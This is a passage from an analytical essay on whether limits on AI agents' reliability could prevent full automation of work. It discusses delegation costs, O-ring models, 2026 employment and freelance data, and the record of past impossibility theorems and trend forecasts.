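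People also make mistakes, which the calculation so far ignores. If a person makes a $5,000 mistake in 2% of tasks and nobody catches it, each task costs $300 when a person does it, and the agent's threshold falls from 82% to 71%. When mistakes are extremely expensive, the other costs hardly matter. Trying the agent is then worthwhile if the results that pass the check are wrong less often than the person's. With an agent that is right 90% of the time and a check that catches 90% of its failures, about 1.1% of accepted results are wrong, which is better than a person who errs in 2% of tasks but worse than one who errs in 0.5%. Operators, procedures and automatic shutdowns keep serious accidents at power plants very rare, so an agent there would have to meet a very high standard, though not one of zero error.

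### From 99% to all of it

If agents can do only some of the tasks in a job, the people who do the rest limit how much gets done. If agents take over 90 hours of a 100-hour project, a person still has to work the other 10, so each person can finish at most 10 times as many projects, even if the agents work instantly. In general, automating a share *f* of the working time multiplies output per person by at most 1/(1 − *f*). Computer designers call this Amdahl's law.

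People also have to check the work of unreliable agents. The last column of the table assumes that checking takes a tenth of the time people used to spend doing the work.

| Share of working time automated | Maximum speed-up without checking | Maximum speed-up with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 100% | No limit | 10 times |

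If people have to check what agents produce, raising the share of work that is automated from 90% to 99% less than doubles the speed-up. Even when agents do all of the work, each person can check at most ten times what they could produce without agents. If nobody has to check, output depends on how many computers a firm can afford rather than how many people it employs. Full automation therefore differs in kind from 99% automation, and a ceiling on reliability could prevent full automation while still allowing most work to be automated.

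### O-ring jobs

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer described a kind of production in which one bad part can ruin the whole. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, output depends on the qualities of all the parts multiplied together. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* illustrates this with a drummer who is mostly on the beat. If a person does each of ten tasks correctly 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds 90% of the time. If an agent with 70% reliability does one of those tasks instead and nobody checks its work, the job succeeds only 64% of the time.

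Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands over some tasks has more time for the others. Suppose a worker has eight hours for four tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. With two hours on each, the product of the four qualities is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend 2 hours and 40 minutes on each of the other three, and the product of those three qualities is about 19. The machine then needs a quality of only 0.84 to keep the overall product at 16, compared with the worker's 2 on the same task.

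The last task is much harder to automate, because once machines do the other three, the worker spends all eight hours on it and reaches a quality of 8. To match that, a machine has to be four times as good as the worker originally was. In such cases partial automation can raise workers' pay, because the value of the whole product now depends on the task they still do.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once to make a profit from automation. Suppose a process has two steps that each work half the time, and the result is worth $1,000 if both work. The expected value is $250. Making one step perfect raises it to $500, and making both perfect raises it to $1,000. If the machine that perfects each step costs $300, a firm loses $50 by buying one but gains $150 by buying both.

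For these reasons, they argue that measures of how many of a job's tasks AI can do will overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives further reasons a job may survive: customers may want to deal with a person, institutions may require someone to be accountable, and lower prices may increase demand for the work.

### Bottlenecks in the whole economy

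In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. He points out that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He calls such tasks weak links and argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so by this logic an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

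Jones and Tonetti (2026) fit a model of this kind to American data in preliminary work, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton economics webinar series, they attribute about half of past growth to automation and find that AI may bring explosive growth, but with a 75-year delay. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that output in their model is only 4% higher by 2040.

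Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that the model assumes a fixed set of tasks, with machines taking over about 2% of the remaining ones each year, which halves the human share about every 35 years. The slow growth comes mostly from another assumption, that abundant output from automated tasks can hardly make up for scarce output from the rest. The blog argues that this second assumption stops mattering once AI is general enough to do the remaining tasks too.

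That objection's arithmetic is correct, and a trend from machines built for particular jobs may be a poor guide to agents that can attempt almost any computer task. But the objection depends on AI being able to do the remaining tasks reliably. If a ceiling prevents that, the bottlenecks will remain, and Jones's model shows how much of the economic gain they could hold back.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) derives conditions for an economy to become partially or fully automated in the long run. Even in the fully automated case, the share of tasks that people do falls only as a power of time. For example, if it fell in proportion to 1/*t* and took 20 years to reach 10%, it would take 200 years to reach 1%.

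### Chains of steps with one check at the end

People don't have to check every step separately. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which an agent can do several in a row before a person checks the final result. A data scientist might define a business question, let AI find and analyse the data and draft a report, then check the report and present the findings.

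Checking several steps together can save time. Suppose that an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, that a check takes 10 minutes and catches every error whether it covers one step or three, and that the agent redoes whatever fails. Checking three steps one by one takes 33 minutes on average, including repeats. All three steps succeed together 73% of the time, so checking only the final result takes 1.37 attempts on average, or about 14 minutes. If the agent got each step right only 50% of the time, checking only the final result would take longer, at 80 minutes compared with 60 for checking each step.

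Chaining can also make it worthwhile to give an agent work that a person does better. Suppose the data scientist could find the data by hand in 5 minutes. If this were the only step, the data scientist should do it, because checking the agent's version would take 11 minutes on average. But adding it to a chain that includes the analysis and the report increases the checking time by only 1.4 minutes.

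Under these assumptions, people spend the least time when the number of steps between checks is roughly one divided by the error rate per step. They would check about every 10 steps at 90% reliability and about every 100 at 99%. A ceiling on how reliable each step can be would therefore limit how far apart the checks could be, but people might still do very little of the work.

Demirer and colleagues also expect automation to advance in sudden jumps. Better AI may change almost nothing until it becomes worthwhile to automate a longer chain of steps, and then a firm reorganises several steps at once. To test the model, they combined ratings of which tasks AI could do with data on how people use Anthropic's models. Steps done by AI tended to occur next to one another. Occupations in which the steps suitable for AI were scattered used AI for fewer of those steps. AI was also more likely to do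 the same kind of step where it did the neighbouring steps. These patterns fit the theory, but a GPT model supplied the order of steps in each occupation, so the test partly depends on whether that order matches how people work.

### Can firms design the people out?

Models with a fixed list of tasks can make the remaining human work look more permanent than it is. Electric lighting, for example, made lighting gas lamps by hand unnecessary, without a robot that could climb a ladder and light each one. In Demirer and colleagues' model, jobs stay fixed only in the short run. Later, firms reorganize them around what AI does well, and human checkpoints between AI steps disappear. Tutoring mixes preparation with constant exchanges between teacher and student, so automating only the preparation saves little. Demirer and colleagues expect AI to take over all of tutoring once it is good enough.

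This is the best argument that full automation doesn't require machines to do every task that exists today. It works well for tasks that exist only because people do the neighbouring ones, such as handovers, progress meetings and copying figures between systems. A check on an agent's work is different, because it exists to catch the agent's mistakes. If agents stay unreliable, a firm can drop the check only where a machine can do it or where the mistakes cost less than the checking. An insurer might pay small claims without human review, but it would be foolish to pay claims for burnt-down factories that way.

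### What employment data show

The models describe what firms could do, while data from 2026 show some of what firms are doing. It's hard to tell how much of that is due to AI.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) track 25,000 American firms that use the payroll company ADP. Since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% in the least exposed. The declines are larger in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, but have no clear relationship with how much people use it as a collaborator.

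The lab's dashboard extends *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which found a 16% relative decline in employment for young workers in exposed occupations. The paper controlled for shocks to individual firms, so the decline can't be due only to firms with many exposed jobs doing badly. The decline also remained when the paper left out technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely.

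Other studies that the Stanford lab cites make the cause less certain. The same age pattern appears in Denmark, but it is unrelated to whether a firm encourages its staff to use AI. Another study attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work. The Budget Lab at Yale finds little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment. AI has probably reduced hiring of young workers in some occupations, but the evidence that it has affected overall employment is weak. The Stanford sample excludes firms that opened or closed during the five years, so it would miss new firms that use agents to do the work of fifty people with ten.

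The lab also tracks 12 indicators of whether AI is making economic growth explosive. By May 2026, seven showed no evidence, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the strong indicators is capital's share of income, which was rising long before ChatGPT. Productivity growth remained in line with recent levels.

A different measure gives a larger number. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from workers who were never hired, rather than from lay-offs.

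The 1.5 million figure is the gap from an extrapolated trend line, about 4.5% of the predicted total, and not an estimate of jobs lost to AI. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Wiener Zeitung's *Warum der Arbeitsmarkt für Berufseinsteiger:innen immer härter wird* cites the same report's finding that value added in the IT sector was 29% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than three years earlier. Partial automation would produce more output with less hiring, but so could firms that hired too many people in 2021 and now make better use of them.

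European data on vacancies suggest that the slowdown isn't confined to beginners. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) covers an indicator by the credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs. Since ChatGPT's launch, growth in vacancies in France has been 12.4% lower for jobs with 10 percentage points more exposure to AI than others in the same sector. The figures for Germany and Sweden were 10.8% and 10.2%. Jobs for people with more than four years' experience were affected about as much as those for beginners. There was no such relationship before ChatGPT, and comparing jobs within a sector removes some other explanations, but the researchers say they can't isolate AI's contribution.

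Companies' own explanations for job cuts are even less reliable. When Barclays announced about 5,000 cuts in October 2026, its chief executive called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake", according to Observer's *Barclays' A.I. Bet Signals a New Era for Corporate Hiring* (2026). The same article reports that the Yale Budget Lab's director suspects some executives of blaming AI for cuts with other causes, such as tariffs and interest rates.

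### What clients pay freelancers for

Freelance markets adjust faster than payrolls because each project is a new decision to hire. A study in *Management Science*, cited in Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, found that postings for the writing and coding work most exposed to AI fell by 21% relative to less exposed work within eight months of ChatGPT's launch. Postings for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. Because the drops closely followed the launches, they are some of the better evidence that AI itself reduced demand.

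A longer study by two UCLA researchers covers 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in categories exposed to AI fell by about 7%. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. Clients may think AI has narrowed the gap between an expert and a cheaper beginner.

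OpenAI and Upwork's joint study, *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects were larger. According to the figures in MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same kind of work and the same month, but hourly rates only 1.5% higher. Freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. So far, AI-related projects seem to need more human work. But clients who mention AI may have more ambitious projects, and the study doesn't claim that AI caused the difference.

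Upwork (2026) had reported a much larger premium in July, with freelancers doing AI work earning 34% more per hour. The two figures needn't match, because the July figure covers earnings and the later one covers posted rates. But much of the 34% probably reflects higher pay in the kinds of work that use AI, since the premium nearly disappears when jobs are compared within the same kind of work. Upwork also reported that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, and that earnings rose for more complex work. This fits the O-ring model, in which the tasks left to humans become more valuable, but Upwork has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it makes money by matching clients with freelancers.

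In *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026), Upwork's chief executive said that clients' agents had been posting job advertisements to find people to finish tasks the agents couldn't, so far without much success.

### Paying for tokens and repairs

Firms complain about two costs in the delegation formula, running agents and dealing with their mistakes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘You just hired a million bad employees’*, reports an estimate by the bank UBS that about 60% of organisations were worried about the cost of tokens. One AI firm told UBS that its spending on Anthropic's models had risen from $20,000 in December to nearly $1 million in July. If the agent in the first example cost $150 per task instead of $50, it would need to succeed 90% of the time, rather than 40%, to be worth trying, even with a perfect check.

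These complaints are directly about AI, but they come from selected firms and interested parties. George Sivulka, who wrote the essay behind the article's headline, runs a company that sells AI software to businesses. He offers no data for the claim that 80% of tokens "do nothing". Firms have started to set spending limits and send simple subtasks to cheaper models, so the cost per task may fall even if reliability doesn't improve.

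Many firms can't yet see a benefit from AI to weigh against its cost. In Upwork's July release, the Stanford economist Nick Bloom says most firms in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives reported little measurable impact from AI.

AI mistakes have also created new work. Search Engine Journal reports that Freelancer.com listings for correcting AI-generated work rose by 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760. AI clearly caused these jobs, but the listings don't measure how often its work needs repair, because people don't post listings for work that needs no correction. The number of listings would also rise if people simply used AI more.

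The delegation formula assumes that a person who takes over from a failed agent starts from scratch, at the usual price. Clients often hope that a repair will be cheaper. One offered the illustrator Todd Van Linda about $500 to fix 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book, and expected each to take 15 minutes. Van Linda, who charges $65 an hour, declined. Another freelancer, Nathan McConnell, spent two to three hours on each card of a tarot deck whose figures had extra fingers and two left feet, which is 200 to 300 hours for the whole deck of roughly 100 cards. The client might have done better to hire an illustrator in the first place.

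## How have earlier impossibility arguments and trend forecasts fared?

People have been making predictions like the one that agents will stay unreliable since the 1950s, when the subject was computers in general. Some argued from a theorem that a technology would never work, and others argued from recent progress that it soon would. Both groups have made famous mistakes, most of which rested on an identifiable false premise.

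### Perceptrons and the missing layer

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about an early type of neural network. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. It can't compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The proof is short. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so *t* can't be negative. Each input on its own must produce a 1, so each weight must exceed *t*. But then the two weights together exceed 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the network outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and the correct output is 0.

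A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and a third outputs 1 if the first unit is on and the second is off.

Minsky and Papert's theorems are true, but many readers concluded from them that all neural networks were a dead end. The course text *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* calls this the most consequential misinterpretation in the history of AI. Papert later wrote in *One AI or Many?*, an essay available on Daily Papert, that their book had demonstrated "something much less".

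Readers had some excuse, since in 1969 nobody knew an efficient way to train networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert also guessed, without proof, that adding layers would not help. That guess looked wrong from 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for adjusting the weights in every layer. Sikka and Sikka similarly went beyond what had been proved when they applied a limit on one forward pass to agents that run thousands of them.

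### Explosions that programs avoided

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill assessed AI for the council that funded British science. He blamed much of the field's disappointing record on combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead, four by each side, means considering 35⁸ sequences, or about 2 trillion. Lighthill was right about the programs of the time, which solved toy problems and failed on larger ones. Britain then cut its AI research.

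The argument fails as a forecast because a program doesn't have to examine every possibility. Once a chess program has found one strong reply to a bad move, it can ignore the other replies. At best, this reduces the 2 trillion sequences to about 3 million. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined some 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The number of sequences still grows exponentially with every move, but Deep Blue only had to look further ahead than Kasparov.

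Theorists gave the explosion a firmer theoretical basis in the 1970s. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that deciding whether a logical formula can be true is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and as hard as anything in NP. Yet chip designers routinely use programs called SAT solvers on formulas with millions of variables. When a solver reaches a dead end, it works out which combination of choices caused it and never tries that combination again. Real circuits have enough regular structure that excluding these combinations saves an enormous amount of work.

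The worst cases still exist. A formula stating that 20 pigeons fit into 19 holes, one to a hole, has only 380 variables and is obviously false. But in 1985 Armin Haken proved that, with the kind of reasoning most SAT solvers use, the number of steps needed to refute such formulas grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. The theory was correct, but problems like this are rare in industry.

### Two limits that held

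Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that a noisy channel has a capacity, a maximum rate at which anyone can send data through it with as few errors as they like. For a channel with bandwidth *B*, signal power *S* and random noise of power *N*, the capacity in bits per second is

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

A telephone line carries a band of about 3,100 hertz. If the signal is 3,000 times as strong as the noise, its capacity is about 36,000 bits per second. Modems for such lines improved from 300 bits per second in 1962 to 33,600 in 1996, doubling about every five years. If that trend had continued, they would have reached 67,200 by 2001, but no ordinary modem ever did.

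Shannon's theorem held because it covers every possible way of encoding data, including those nobody has invented yet. It also concerns typical noise, which engineers can measure on a real line, rather than a constructed worst case. The Sikka theorem does not cover every possible method, and it does not address typical conditions.

Even so, home internet connections kept getting faster because engineers changed the channel. They first used a digital link at the provider's end, which removed a source of noise, and then sent data over the same copper wires at much higher frequencies. An estimate that treated the capacity of a telephone call as the capacity of the wire would have been too low by a factor of hundreds.

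Processor clock speeds hit a physical limit. The heat a transistor gives off is roughly proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage times the clock speed. When engineers made transistors 1.4 times smaller, capacitance and voltage both fell by that factor, so the clock could run 1.4 times faster while each transistor gave off half the heat. Twice as many transistors fit on a chip of the same size, so its total heat stayed the same.

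In the mid-2000s, voltages could no longer fall at that rate, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With a constant voltage, the same shrinking doubles the heat from each square millimetre. Intel's processors went from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every two years. Another 20 years at that pace would have brought them past 3,000 gigahertz, but Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz.

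The rise in clock speeds is the best example here of a long, well-measured trend that stopped. The trend depended on voltage continuing to fall as transistors shrank, and it didn't. Computing power still kept growing because chipmakers went on adding processors to each chip, and today's AI models run on chips with thousands of them.

### Simon, Hinton and driverless cars

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. At the time, programs could prove theorems in elementary logic and solve puzzles. Simon assumed that the same methods would work for the rest of human work, and he had no measurements of progress on that work to extrapolate. In 1958, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty.

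Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both dates have passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, despite using AI widely. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and perform procedures, so he had extended a forecast about one task to the whole occupation.

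Several forecasts for driverless cars missed their dates. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. Elon Musk promised a drive across the United States without human help by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he expected a million Tesla robotaxis the next year.

The cars could already drive well on most roads, but they had to be as safe as human drivers, and Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for every traffic death. A flawless 3,000-mile trip shows with 95% confidence only that a car fails less than once in 1,000 miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show that a car's fatality rate was as low as that of human drivers. Impressive demonstrations can't distinguish 99% reliability from the far higher reliability needed to match human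 drivers.

### Recent forecasts of time horizons

Recent forecasts of AI's measured abilities have tended to be too low. In late 2025, when the best published 50% time horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, a METR employee informally polled colleagues on what it would be at the end of 2026. Twelve respondents gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. They also thought there was a considerable chance that METR would have no comparable figure to report.

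In November 2026 METR published new results that included longer tasks. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If this is a 50% horizon on comparable tasks, it is an outcome that METR's staff had given less than a one-in-three chance.

Cotra, who now works at METR, had made a similar forecast in January and explained the arithmetic behind it. The table compares that forecast with what different trends implied, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of roughly five hours.

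| Basis of the forecast for the end of 2026 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Trend from 2019 to 2025 | 16 hours |
| METR staff poll, approximate median | just over 20 hours |
| Cotra's median in January | 24 hours |
| Trend since 2024 | 43 hours |
| Trend in 2025 alone | 54 hours |
| Cotra's revised guess, after Opus 4.6 | over 100 hours |

A working week is about 40 hours, so the trend since 2024 came closest. Cotra's first forecast relied too much on the older, slower trend, and the revision probably overcorrected after one surprising result. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee had warned against reading much into that result, writing in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

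The expert panel's forecast was also too low. By May, the Mythos preview had nearly reached the 80% horizon that the panel had expected for the end of 2026.

Optimists have made mistakes too. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes a scenario that had seemed reasonably plausible, in which larger training runs would raise the 50% horizon to eight hours by mid-2025. GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours that August, and Greenblatt moved towards slower timelines. Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but METR found a much larger speed-up at Anthropic.

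Even a forecast that is right about test results can be wrong about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's tests gives task lengths, or "horizons", that are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks has grown much more slowly than the tests suggest. That finding is less certain because staff may give agents harder tasks as the models improve. Still, the gap between real and extrapolated horizons is large enough to be a good reason not to read METR's horizons as forecasts of automation.

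### Mathematics and other questions fixed in advance

In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, climate technology and other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to this happening by 2025, and AI experts had given 8.6%.

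Sixteen months later, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Claude has since cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Anyone who thought in 2022 that AI was decades away from solving olympiad problems would have been badly unprepared for 2026.

Forecasters with more recent data did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The best score when the survey began was 2%, or 24% counting a model announced soon afterwards. The forecasters were too optimistic about one programming test (88% forecast, 81% actual) and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test (62% forecast,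 82% actual), partly because some of them considered how hard the cybersecurity test looked instead of extending the trend. They also expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Forecasters also sometimes overestimate technological progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it is.

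Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so their success is weaker support for extrapolating a fast exponential than it may seem.

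### Can these cases supply a base rate?

Two of the five limits described here held, which gives a base rate (the share of similar cases in which something happened) of 40%. If the five were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 5% to 85%, which is too wide to be of much use.

The impossibility arguments people remember are far from a random sample. People still talk about *Perceptrons* because neural networks later succeeded, whereas limits that hold get little attention. For example, no program can losslessly shrink every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones. Engineers accept this and build something else. Limits would look far more binding if we counted all such results, and much weaker if we counted only theorems that critics used to dismiss an entire technology. The narrower count would leave out Shannon's limit on channel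 capacity, for example, since he never claimed it would prevent worldwide communication.

People also misjudge forecasters' accuracy because they remember failures more than successes. Suppose half of 100 forecasts come true, and people remember 80% of the failures but only 10% of the successes. They will remember 40 failures and five successes, and conclude that forecasters are right one time in nine. Many histories of AI include Simon's failed prediction, but few people will remember in 2060 that a survey predicted the FrontierMath result almost exactly.

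The tournament and the 2025 survey largely avoid this problem because the organisers chose their questions before anyone knew the answers. But the AI questions within each are not independent, since the same improvements in models affected all the scores. The questions also cover only a few years and mostly concern tests. The results support a modest expectation that short-term forecasts of AI scores will be roughly right or too low, but they can't be used to estimate how often claims about whole occupations prove right.

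All the dated predictions of broad automation described here failed, but some missed by much more than others. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, three years after Brin's date. Simon's prediction has still not come true, though its deadline passed in 1985.

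## How should a forecaster update when theory and trends disagree?

A forecaster can't infer from past cases how likely any particular limit is, so each argument for a limit needs its own assessment. Often the argument doesn't conflict with the trend. A theorem that agents must fail on some inputs concerns the worst case, while an automation rate is an average. If 1% of projects were permanently beyond agents, the automation rate could still climb from 15.8% to 99%, and nobody following the trend would notice the limit until the rate neared 99%.

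Theory and trend conflict only if a forecast requires success on the cases that the theorem excludes. A forecast that agents will do most freelance projects doesn't require this, but a forecast of full automation might.

### Five questions about a limit

A short test shows whether a limit argument threatens full automation:

1. Is the proof valid?
2. Does its model match the agents people actually use, with tools and memory?
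3. Does the work contain the hard cases?
4. Does the limit bind at realistic sizes?
5. Would it bind humans too?

The argument is a threat only if the first four answers are yes and the last is no.

A forecaster who can't follow a proof can still find out whether it has been checked by experts or in Lean, and whether it depends on an unproved conjecture. The other questions take less mathematics. To judge whether the hard cases and problem sizes occur in practice, the forecaster can ask for an example from a real job, with the number of items and steps.

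Whether the theoretical model matches real agents depends partly on their software. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argues that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, isn't a pure language model. He describes its core as deterministic code, largely a single if-then statement with 486 branch points. Marcus has long argued for such hybrids and sees Claude Code as a vindication. But if he is right about the design, a proof about language models alone can't settle what Claude Code can do.

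The table applies the test to four of the theoretical arguments.

| Argument | Valid? | Matches agents? | Hard cases in the work? | Binds at realistic sizes? | Binds humans too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sikka and Sikka's theorem | No | No | Seldom | In few of its own examples | Yes, given the same computers |
| One forward pass can't follow every long chain of steps | Yes, if a standard conjecture holds | No, agents can write the steps down | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, without paper |
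| Every model gets infinitely many questions wrong | Yes | No, it leaves out tools | None known | Not shown | Yes |
| Some routing and packing problems need extremely long calculations | Yes, if P ≠ NP | Yes, for exact answers | Sometimes | On large worst cases | Yes |

None of the four arguments passes. One that did would probably be less like a theorem and more like an empirical finding, for example that agents keep misreading what clients want, that more training and better tools don't help, and that competent people seldom make the same mistake.

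### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Few forecasters can be certain of their answers to all five questions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this when they studied estimates of very unlikely catastrophes, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. A calculation gives the probability of an event only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

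*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the report is flawed.

A proof that full automation is impossible shouldn't reduce a forecast to zero, because the proof may be wrong. A forecaster who is 90% sure of the proof, and would otherwise give full automation a 60% chance, should still give it 6% (10% of 60%). If the proof turns out to be wrong, the forecast should return to 60% but go no higher, because refuting an argument against automation isn't evidence that automation is coming.

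Serious flaws in published papers are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results.

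The formula also lowers forecasts that are close to certain. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, describes such adjustments in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Its model gave a probability of nearly 90% that AI would automate coding by January 2035, and one author cut this to 80% to allow for factors the model leaves out. The formula gives the same result assuming an 80% chance that the model is sound and a 40% chance of automated coding otherwise. Another author, Eli Lifland, had predicted a similar milestone for 2030 when an earlier model's forecast was December 2028, and now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

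### A worked forecast

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 0.2 probability to a binding limit on agents, meaning one that passes the five-question test. The forecaster thinks that full automation by some date has a probability of 0.05 with such a limit and 0.6 without it. (The 0.05 allows for a new kind of AI that the limit doesn't cover.) The forecast is then

0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.49.

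Now a test result arrives that is three times as likely without a limit as with one (for example, 60% likely without a limit and 20% with one). The odds against a limit rise from 4:1 to 12:1. The probability of a limit therefore falls from 0.2 to 1/13, or about 0.08, and the forecast rises to about 0.56.

Even proof that no limit exists would raise the forecast only to 0.60. The remaining doubt is about how long automation will take without a limit. Raising that 0.60 to 0.70 would move the original forecast to 0.57, slightly further than the test result moved it. A forecaster with these beliefs should probably spend more time studying the speed of progress than rereading the theorem.

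The theorem matters more to someone who finds it convincing:

| Probability of a binding limit | Forecast of full automation by the date |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 |

Ord and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the probability in the left column. They divide an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations, then multiply the probabilities that each is good enough. For a theorem about agents, a forecaster might assign 0.99 to complexity theory, 0.25 to the model of an agent and 0.8 to the proof, for a product of about 0.2. If Lean then confirmed the proof, the product would rise only to 0.25 and the forecast would fall from 0.49 to 0.46. Evidence that raised confidence in the model from 0.25 to 0.75 would instead lower the forecast to 0.27, so in this example it matters far more whether the theorem describes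 real agents than whether its proof has been checked.

### Why early data say little about a ceiling

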